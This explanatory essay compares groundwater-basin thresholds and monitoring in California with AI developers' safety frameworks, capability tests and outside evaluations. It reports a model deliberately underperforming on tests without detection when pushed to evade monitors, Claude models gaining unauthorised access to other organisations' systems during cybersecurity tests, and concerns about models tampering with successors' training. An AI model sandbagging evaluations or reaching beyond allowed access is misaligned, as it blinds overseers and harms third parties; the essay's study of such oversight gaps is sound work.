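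On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the one about Mythos 5.2 concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

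The Tule agencies used a forecast to justify a lower limit, whereas Anthropic used one to declare a crossing early, which is safer. But the episode also shows that the threshold is now far removed from anything a tester can examine. In 2023, a tester could give the model a task and see whether it finished. A doubling of progress depends on the whole company, including its staff and computers, so no test of one model could establish it.

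### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI produced the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. They scored each of the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions. For each of the 780 resulting scores, the team recorded the supporting passages, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see the basis for any score they dispute.

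A framework that earned full marks would state the maximum risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then pair each level of danger with a level of protection, as in the earlier calculation, where a much more capable model was acceptable only if a filter stopped nine in ten groups. The company would also commit to pausing if it could not achieve the required protection.

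No company came close. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so much of the shortfall has nothing to do with the limits of science. But the same exercise gives very different results for different parts of a framework:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
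|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that methods of analysing AI risk may still need to be invented. Every company assessed scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies' thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions.

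There are reasons for some caution about the percentages. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this study, and it draws on nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have had decades to develop their methods. The team acknowledges that scoring involves subjective judgement, and that it assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could also behave better or worse than its document suggests. The study predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its finding about tolerated risk seems the most secure, because it holds for all 12 companies and anyone can check that the figures are missing.

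Companies agree on what a framework should contain, but not on the levels at which to set thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described the usual contents in 2024. Stelling and colleagues summarise them as thresholds, safeguards, commitments to pause, arrangements for making decisions, and ways of identifying and assessing risks. METR has also compared the companies' policies. Its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a model document for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on that comparison, with some sections left as placeholders. Other researchers whom Stelling and colleagues cite found that companies define thresholds unclearly and have done too little to harmonise them.

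### What the law requires a threshold to contain

The EU Code's safety chapter requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also explain how they will use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither document specifies what level of capability is dangerous. SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe the size of the disaster, and developers must still decide how capable a model has to be before such a disaster becomes a material risk.

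That freedom lets companies call a threshold measurable without defining its terms. OpenAI's governance framework describes its tiers for cyberattack as "measurable thresholds", but the tier equivalent to High refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" and "reasonably hardened targets", which someone would have to define before measuring either one.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to stay vague. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. It would be easy to show that a company had broken a promise to act when a model scored 80 percent on a named test, but a company that promised to act on "meaningful" assistance could argue for years about what the word means. SB 53 does not penalise companies for choosing such vague terms. California's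 groundwater system gives agencies a reason to be specific, because the Department can reject a plan for being too vague before anyone has broken it. The Department rejected the Tule agencies' definition of subsidence away from the canal for this reason.

### The case for and against qualitative thresholds

The developers have a reasonable case for relying on judgement, and Astra is the best evidence for it. If OpenAI had defined Critical in April 2025 as a score of 90 percent on the best available cyber test, and that test had been anything like ExploitBench, a model could have reached the threshold by remembering answers. Once several models had scored 100 percent, nobody could have used the test to tell them apart. OpenAI had to build a new test from flaws that were only weeks old. A framework that named its tests would need revising every few months, and critics would then accuse the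 company of changing its standards to suit itself.

A precise number also doesn't help if nobody can measure it. Anthropic set a sixfold buffer, but its own staff could not establish it with any confidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes the task as preparing for capabilities "that have not yet emerged", which makes tests hard to design.

A published threshold would also give developers a target. A company that wanted its model to score under 90 percent could train it to do badly on that kind of question while leaving most of the dangerous ability intact. The company might do this unintentionally, because staff working to a deadline tend to fix whatever is delaying the release.

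Stelling and colleagues, however, complain that thresholds lack measurable conditions of any kind, "quantitative or qualitative", so they are not asking for a single score. OpenAI could have written in April 2025 that a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it finds an unknown flaw in the current version of a major browser and uses it to run commands on the computer. That condition contains no score, and it would not have become outdated, because browsers change and the flaw has to be new. A company would also find it hard to teach a model the answer in advance, and an outside expert could repeat the test. Astra's assessment came very close to this test, so such a condition is clearly practical, at least for cyberattacks.

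Biology is harder, since nobody can run the equivalent test. A developer could still commit to a trial like the one with 153 novices and state beforehand what increase in the novices' success rate would be "meaningful". Because the estimates from that trial ranged so widely, the developer would also need to explain how sure it had to be of the increase.

The worry that developers will train to the test is mainly a reason not to publish the questions. OpenAI's staff already choose indicative thresholds in advance, so the company could give them to a regulator or an outside evaluator before testing begins. A developer could still game its own tests, but it could not raise the thresholds after seeing the results.

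Critics have also asked for more levels. OpenAI's first framework had four, and in 2025 the company dropped Low and Medium because they did not affect its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, concedes that the lower levels may have done little in practice but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. A groundwater agency can similarly use readings well above its minimum threshold to see how fast the margin is shrinking. OpenAI restored a lowest tier in its 2026 governance framework.

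The developers are right that a test score alone should not decide whether a model is dangerous, but they should still state beforehand what evidence would. California's regulations require a local agency to qualify its threshold by how well it understands the basin. A developer could similarly set a provisional condition, explain how unsure it is, and publish any revisions with reasons. Anthropic's version history already does part of this.

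OpenAI now wants the companies to set some thresholds together. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December, the company has called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. Common rules would reduce the disadvantage to a company that held back alone and make it harder for one company to change a threshold as its own models approached it.

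One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It is numerical, and a model cannot reach the best possible score as easily as on an exam. But like training compute, it measures general ability and is only distantly related to any particular harm, so OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. The company has not proposed a perplexity threshold.

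## Deciding when readings add up to a breach

A low reading at one well might be the first sign that a whole basin is running short, or it might only mean that a neighbour was running a large pump when the technician arrived. The breach rule, which sets how many low readings count as an undesirable result, has to distinguish between these cases.

In its draft guidance, the California Department of Water Resources describes two hypothetical basins. In one, water levels in half of the wells are below their minimum thresholds. In the other, only one well's water level is below its threshold, but it is 800 feet below. Both basins probably have an undesirable result, so a breach rule should catch both, but the Tule subbasin's first rule would have missed them.

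### From half the wells to any one of them

In their 2020 plans, the Tule agencies counted falling water levels as an undesirable result only if the water was below the minimum threshold at more than half of a management area's monitoring sites for two consecutive years. A management area is a part of the basin with its own thresholds.

Suppose that a management area has 20 monitoring wells, and that nine of them are below their thresholds every year until 2040. Nine is 45 percent of 20, so the agency never has to report a breach. Ten wells would not be enough either, because the rule requires more than half. In 2022 five of the six plans switched to a rule under which one site is enough. The two rules give very different results:

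| What happens at the 20 wells | More than half, two years running | Any one site |
|---|---|---|
| One well is below its threshold in one year | No breach | Breach |
| Nine wells are below every year for 20 years | No breach | Breach |
| Eleven wells are below every other year | No breach | Breach |
| Eleven wells are below two years running | Breach | Breach |

Nine low readings could mean that hundreds of household wells are in trouble, perhaps all in the same few towns. The California Department of Water Resources objected to the first rule because it allowed water levels to keep falling at up to half of the sites. The agencies had not explained why they chose 50 percent, or how that figure related to the loss of pumping capacity they said they wanted to avoid. Most of their thresholds were also below the lowest levels on record, so a well could be in serious difficulty before it counted.

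The result also depended on where an agency drew its boundaries. Six low wells in a management area of ten wells would be a breach, but if a boundary put three of them in each of two ten-well areas, neither area would be in breach.

The agencies used the same 50 percent figure for subsidence, where it made even less sense. Water flows along a canal by gravity, so one sunken stretch can restrict deliveries to everyone downstream, even if the ground is stable elsewhere. Eastern Tule, one of the agencies whose land the Friant-Kern Canal crosses, had already adopted a stricter subsidence rule, under which one site was enough for a breach.

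The single-site rule is much better for people whose wells are failing, and the California Department of Water Resources welcomed it for water quality. But it did not make the plans adequate for water levels, because most of the thresholds were still based on a forecast of continued pumping. The sixth plan, Tri-County's, was so unclear that staff could not tell whether one low site would count as a breach.

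Counting every low reading does produce more false alarms. Suppose that each of the 20 wells has a 2 percent chance per year of giving a falsely low reading. The chance of at least one false reading somewhere is:

1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> = 33 percent

The agency would then declare a false breach about one year in three. It could avoid most of these by sending the technician back to measure again. If the second reading had the same small chance of error, and the cause of the first error was gone, the chance of any well being misread twice would be under 1 percent. A repeat visit takes days, while confirmation under the first Tule rule took a year.

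### Tiers along the Friant-Kern Canal

If the only possible outcomes are breach and no breach, an agency has little reason to act until the damage is nearly done. Eastern Tule's plan for the land along the canal avoids this with a series of tiers. The plan divides the land into 96 zones: eight half-mile-wide strips along each side of the canal, each cut into six sections from north to south. Twice a year, the agency uses satellite radar readings to work out how far each zone has sunk. As a zone moves up the tiers, the agency applies tighter restrictions there, including cuts in pumping.

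| Tier | Sinking in the zone | Room left before the three-foot limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.49 feet | More than 1.5 feet |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1.99 feet | Between 1 and 1.5 feet |
| 3 | 2.0 to 2.49 feet | Between half a foot and 1 foot |
| 4 | 2.5 to 2.99 feet | Half a foot or less |

This is a good design because farmers can see the next restriction coming, and the agency does not have to cut pumping in a stable zone just because the ground is sinking ten miles away. It also lowers the stakes of any one dispute. If a farmer and the agency disagree about whether a zone has sunk 1.9 or 2.0 feet, they are arguing about the next restriction, not whether the whole plan has failed.

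But the tiers measure how far the land has sunk, not how fast. The agencies intended the three feet to last from 2020 to 2040, which allows an average of 0.15 feet a year. By early 2023, according to the California Department of Water Resources, the land around the canal had sunk about 1.5 feet, which is half the allowance in roughly three years, or 0.5 feet a year. At that pace, the remaining allowance would be gone by about 2026. A zone would pass through each of the upper tiers in a single year, so the agency would get about two satellite readings to tell whether its latest restriction had worked.

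The plan did not say how quickly the sinking would slow. The Department warned that, without a convincing explanation, it would assume a basin using up its allowance this fast was not on track. It also warned that the rate of sinking would probably count against future plans. State regulations require a subsidence threshold to cover both rate and extent. Staff thought the tiers were meant to meet this requirement, but the plan did not make that clear. A couple of monitoring sites also seemed to have thresholds of more than three feet.

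The Tule agencies acknowledged that some sinking would continue after 2040, but did not estimate how much. That amount determines how early the last tier has to start. If the land would sink another foot after all pumping ended, an agency that stopped the pumps at 2.5 feet of sinking would end up at 3.5. It would have to stop them at two feet to stay within the limit.

Tri-County's plan does include a check on how fast contamination is rising. The agency looks for rising concentrations at its monitoring sites before they reach the threshold, and compares them with changes in water level to decide how to respond.

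### Leaving room for a drought

The margin between the measurable objective and the minimum threshold helps only an agency that keeps its water levels near the objective, because an agency that treats the minimum threshold as its target has no reserve when a drought comes.

Interim milestones allow an agency to plan for a temporary breach. The California Department of Water Resources gives an example of a basin with eight monitoring wells, where water levels below their thresholds at three or more wells count as an undesirable result. If levels at three wells fall below their thresholds for several years and then recover, the basin has had an undesirable result. The Department would still consider it sustainably managed, because the agency had planned for the decline in its milestones and carried out the projects that reversed it. If levels at the same three wells keep falling, the Department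 says it would probably step in at one of the five-year checks, before the 20 years end.

A margin protects well owners only if the agency starts from the water level at which harm occurs and sets the threshold above it. The 2020 Tule plans mostly set their thresholds below a forecast water level instead. According to the California Department of Water Resources, the agencies took the lowest milestone of the first ten years and subtracted the change in water levels between 2007 and 2016, a period that included severe drought. This gave farmers room to pump through another drought by making the thresholds deeper.

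### Ruling a capability out, and ruling it in

A groundwater agency at least has 20 readings of the same kind. An AI developer may have a multiple-choice test in virology, a report from experts who spent a week trying to get dangerous help from the model, and a trial with novices, and must turn them into one verdict. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practices among the large developers, describes the main ways of doing this:

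- Compare the new model with an older one. If it is weaker than a model that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer can usually stop there.
- Test for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that an attacker could not do without. If experts think that novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, and the model cannot supply those skills, the developer can rule the danger out.
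- Simulate a large part of an attack, using harmless substitutes, and measure how much the model helps.

The comparisons and bottleneck tests, like some of OpenAI's tests, are mostly useful for showing that a model lacks a capability. A positive result leads to more testing or precautionary safeguards. Only the simulations come close to showing that a model has the capability.

Ruling out has weaknesses too. Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or an attacker might combine two models that each lack a different skill. A verdict can also go out of date as users find better ways to prompt a model after its release. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may leave a buffer for such improvements, or treat a result as valid only for a limited time. The buffer serves the same purpose as the margin a groundwater agency leaves for drought.

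Comparing each model only with the last one can also hide a large cumulative gain. If every new model is 5 percent better than its predecessor, no single comparison looks alarming, but the tenth is 63 percent better than the original. In a 2026 system card, a document on a model's safety testing, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, partly because the model's research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. Such a comparison is reasonable for one step, but the error accumulates over many. To limit it, some developers run a full assessment after a preset increase in performance or length of time, no matter how far away the threshold seems.

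Developers also watch for early warnings during training by tracking perplexity and scores on quick tests for sudden departures from the pattern of earlier models. The Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably infer real-world abilities from such a jump. Like a rising contaminant level, a jump is a reason to look more closely and perhaps to tighten security for the rest of training. An unexpectedly low score also deserves investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

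### When judgement overrides the tests

Exceeding a test's threshold does not always lead a developer to conclude that a model has reached a given level. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique published on an online forum, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times faster in one test. The threshold was 100 times. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the lower of its two levels for AI research.

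That conclusion may have been right. The result came from one experimental setup, and someone can excel at speeding up programs without being able to do all of an entry-level researcher's job. But Anthropic then had to rely on other evidence, and it had little. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the model had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so the verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

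An AI company's staff probably know better than anyone whether a model could replace their junior colleagues, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and 16 people is a small sample. The equivalent for a groundwater agency would be to measure water levels below its threshold and then ask 16 of its own engineers whether they thought the basin was dry.

### Acting before the verdict

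Anthropic's policy in 2025 included a rule for unclear cases. A model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. The equivalent for a groundwater agency would be to count a broken gauge as a breach until someone repaired it.

The company applied this approach in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established whether the model needed stronger safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it put them in place because it could not rule out the need, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes automated filters that check questions and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of information about weapons. It also describes more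 than 100 security controls that protect the model from theft, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make a file as large as a model slow to steal.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed these safeguards, but the company expected that a successor might. It also kept the option of relaxing them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, which makes a precautionary decision much easier to take.

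In 2026 Anthropic faced a similar doubt at a higher level of danger. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that the conclusion about new weapons depended mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its ideas and strategic judgement lacking.

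The existing safeguards may also be strong enough for the higher level. But under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, and a somewhat uncertain judgement might not have been enough. The policy had changed by then. *Section 2*, an outside summary of an April 2026 Anthropic system card, describes less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk. The change allows a more sensible answer in unusual cases, but it removes a clear rule about what happens when the evidence is incomplete.

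OpenAI added safeguards when it could not yet rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection against theft, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. It confirmed 25 days later that Astra had reached Critical. If it had waited for that confirmation, its staff would have spent those weeks working with an extremely capable hacking tool under weaker controls.

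### How many tests should count

The choice between one site and half the sites has a close equivalent in AI testing. Suppose that a developer runs four tests for a dangerous ability. A dangerous model passes each test, meaning that it shows the ability, 80 percent of the time. A safe model passes each one 10 percent of the time, perhaps because it has seen some of the answers in training. If the results are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes all four is:

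0.8<sup>4</sup> = 41 percent

The chance that it passes at least one is:

1 − 0.2<sup>4</sup> = 99.8 percent

A safe model's chance of passing at least one is:

1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 34 percent

The same arithmetic gives the results for the rules in between:

| Passes needed for a breach | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 41% | 0.01% |
| At least three | 82% | 0.4% |
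| At least two | 97% | 5% |
| Any one | 99.8% | 34% |

A developer who requires all four tests to come back positive will miss more than half of the dangerous models, even though each test is fairly good. Requiring two looks like the best compromise here, but the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who suffers it.

When a developer misses a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on the public, who had no say in the rule. When it flags a safe one, the developer pays for the delay and the extra safeguards, and some of its customers lose out too. Anthropic admits that its filters may sometimes block legitimate questions. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security tasks. Similarly, with groundwater, households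 lose their water after a missed breach and farmers lose part of their crop after a false one. In both cases false alarms affect the party that writes the rule more directly than missed breaches do, so an outsider should check that it has given enough weight to missed breaches.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. A model will probably fail all four tests for the same reason if the testers are bad at bringing out its full ability, or if it recognises that it is being tested and holds back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when staff pushed it to evade their monitors, although the company found that it was otherwise more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions.

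Even a small chance of a shared failure makes the any-one rule miss many more dangerous models. Suppose that all four tests miss one dangerous model in ten because of something they have in common. The any-one rule then misses about one in ten instead of one in 600, and adding a fifth test of the same kind would hardly help. In the extreme case, where the four tests always agree, every rule in the table catches 80 percent of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of safe ones. A developer therefore gains more from tests that would fail for different reasons, such as an automated exam, an attempt by outside experts and a trial with novices.

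Different responses can have different triggers, as the tiers along the canal show. One positive result could require the developer to hold back the release, restrict access inside the company and test again, which might take a few weeks. Two could require the full set of safeguards. The developer could then act on weak evidence, because the first response would cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. This works only while the developer controls the model, because once it has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot tighten the restrictions after the next result.

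## Monitoring, and the gaps reviewers have found

A breach rule can only count readings that somebody has taken. If an agency has no well in the part of its basin that is drying out, it will never find a breach there, even under a rule that requires only one low site. Reviewers have found gaps of this kind in both groundwater plans and AI safety tests.

### How a well earns the label "representative"

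California's regulations require a local agency to explain what its monitoring network is for, including how it will "monitor impacts to the beneficial uses or users of groundwater". The agency therefore needs readings from the places where people would lose their water, not just an accurate average for the basin.

An agency sets thresholds only at its representative monitoring sites, so a low reading anywhere else does not count towards a breach. The choice of sites is therefore about as important as the thresholds. For each site, the agency must have "adequate evidence demonstrating that the site reflects general conditions in the area", according to the rule as quoted by staff at the State Water Resources Control Board.

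Suppose an agency wants one well to represent 40 household wells in a village. To justify this, it could show that the well draws on the same aquifer at about the same depth, and that its water level has risen and fallen with theirs in years when both were measured. A deep farm well in the middle of the village might not qualify, because a layer of clay can separate two aquifers, and the deep one can hold steady while the shallow one drains.

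### Tulare Lake's changing list of wells

In Tulare Lake, the list of sites kept changing. Board staff compared the agencies' two plans with their annual reports, which cover "water years" ending in September:

| Document | Representative sites |
|---|---|
| 2020 plan | 70 named |
| Report for water year 2020 | 49 with a reported level |
| Report for water year 2021 | 50 with a reported level |
| 2022 plan | 56 named |
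| Report for water year 2022 | 53 with a reported level |

The first report left out 21 of the 70 sites. Sites can be missing for innocent reasons, such as an owner refusing access or a pump running when the technician arrives. But a dry monitoring well gives no water level either, so the missing sites could include the worst ones. Board staff warned that the inconsistency "may mask whether undesirable results in particular areas are occurring".

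An invented example shows how. An agency has ten sites. In the first year the water is 100 feet down at the six western sites and 200 feet down at the four eastern ones. In the second year the west does not change and the east drops to 220 feet, but the agency reports only one of the eastern wells. The average depth in the first year is:

(6 × 100 + 4 × 200) ÷ 10 = 140 feet

In the second year the true average is:

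(6 × 100 + 4 × 220) ÷ 10 = 148 feet

But the average of the seven wells in the report is:

(6 × 100 + 1 × 220) ÷ 7 = 117 feet

The basin appears to have gained 23 feet in a year when the east lost 20. The agency could also miss a breach. If the eastern threshold is 210 feet and three low sites make a breach, the agency has four low sites but reports only one. It could avoid both errors by comparing only wells measured in both years and by listing each missing well and why it is missing. Board staff asked the Tulare Lake agencies to use the same wells every year.

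The agencies' threshold and monitoring network gave little protection to people with the shallowest wells in the basin. The 2022 plan treated a shallow zone near the Kings River separately from the rest of the shallow aquifer but named no representative monitoring well in it, and the Department concluded that the agencies would be unable to monitor or manage conditions there. Board staff asked for new monitoring wells in the zone, partly to protect people who drink the water and partly to start collecting data on how the river and the aquifer affect each other. They also asked for more monitoring wells in the rest of the shallow aquifer, where the agencies had set the threshold at the aquifer's floor.

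### Readings between visits

Board staff also found that the agencies measured some sites only once a year and very few sites more than twice a year. Suppose a household's well is 180 feet deep. The water is 130 feet down in April, 190 feet in August when farms pump hardest, and 160 feet in October. The household has no water in August, which daily readings from a sensor would show but spring and autumn readings would not.

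In February 2026 the California Water Data Consortium published recommendations to the Board on telemetry, the automatic transmission of readings by cellular, radio or satellite links. The recommendations cover water use in general, not just the wells in groundwater plans. *Realizing the Promise of Telemetered Water Data in California* (Milonova, 2026) describes how a committee of water users, officials, nonprofits and academics examined ten possible uses. One was capturing floodwater to refill aquifers, which requires a permit. The flood can end before anyone confirms that enough water is available. Faster data on river flows would help with this use and with seven of the other nine.

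The committee also noted that some decisions do not need real-time data and recommended that the Board work out where telemetry is worth the cost. Getting people to take part may be the bigger obstacle. California has had rules on measuring water use for more than ten years, yet compliance remains low, and the data that users do submit often have inconsistent units or formatting errors. Milonova explains that many users do not know what the state will do with their data and that some worry about exposing themselves to enforcement.

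For groundwater, sensors would probably be most useful near clusters of shallow household wells, where a few bad weeks matter. They would not help in the zone near the Kings River until someone drilled a well there.

### Tests that models outgrow

AI developers can log nearly everything a model does, so they have less trouble measuring often enough than measuring in the right places. OpenAI's governance framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which leaves a gap like the one near the Kings River, although OpenAI did explain its choice. A less obvious gap appears when a test exists but models have become too good for it.

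The evaluator METR usually measures a model's "time horizon". Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

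At that rate, models would need only about seven months to reach tasks four times as long as the ones they can manage today. Building the tests takes a lot of work. If an evaluator wanted 40 tasks of about 100 hours each, and timed three people on every task, it would need:

40 × 100 × 3 = 12,000 hours

That is about six years of full-time work by one skilled person, for a set of tasks that might stay difficult for less than a year.

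METR also added more open-ended tasks. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are directly relevant to thresholds for AI research because much of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth trying.

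A computer can mark a coding task in seconds, but a person has to judge each answer to an open-ended task, and another evaluator's staff might judge it differently. Developers will therefore tend to have many test results on coding and few on judgement, like a groundwater agency that puts all its monitoring wells beside the road because they are easy to reach there. If models' judgement improved quickly, the coding tests might not show it.

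### Use inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that a company's staff may use a model long before the public does. By the time of release, a model with the wrong aims might already have tampered with its successor's training. Testing the model alone also does not show whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

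Some evaluators have begun to look inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a one-month window. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists episodes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, including an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

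The closest AI equivalent to Tulare Lake's missing wells is a gap in Anthropic's search of its own records. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them a real connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. They had used an AI agent to pick out the transcripts where internet access was possible, and the agent missed some.

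Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling files to share with METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this and for checking that its wider search could find the four cases it already knew about. But four cases are a weak check, because a search that missed three incidents in ten would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup> = 24 percent). The episode also suggests that outside access can help before the outsider reads anything, because the company found its own mistake while preparing the files.

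### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

METR published three sets of findings in 2026 on Anthropic's own risk assessments. In the first, METR (2026) examined the claim in the company's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. METR objected to the small size of the staff survey behind that claim, the framing of its questions, and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative response. In a survey of 16 people, each answer accounts for about 6 percentage points. A groundwater agency would make the same mistake if it recorded an unmeasured well as above its threshold.

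METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. Such evidence is fair for a model with many users, but it would not exist for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

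The second review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In August Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for its models as of 15 July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this rating as a best guess, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

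This is much weaker reassurance than the word "low" suggests. It is like calling a groundwater basin safe because nobody there owns a large pump yet. That conclusion would hold only until somebody bought one, and an AI developer expects to have a more capable model within months. Anthropic's own August report lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

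The review was also limited, because METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic did neither, though METR made small wording changes after its comments. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

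METR had far more material for the third assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that between 12 August and 29 October, METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and spoke to researchers. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

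Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR's main statistical analysis gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling, so the uncertainty was much larger than the gap between the main estimate and the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

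According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. An evaluator working from records can catch a miscounted survey but cannot tell whether the company's testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's full ability. A groundwater inspector who reads an agency's logbook but never measures a well has the same problem.

The assessment also came late. METR published it on 5 November, 113 days after the date Anthropic's report covered. Models' time horizons double in about 110 days at the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured.

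### What outside evaluators may see and publish

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern because a guide to speeding up AI research could itself increase the risk. But METR could only describe where the redactions mattered, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

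Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators in October. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has "employee-like access". Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

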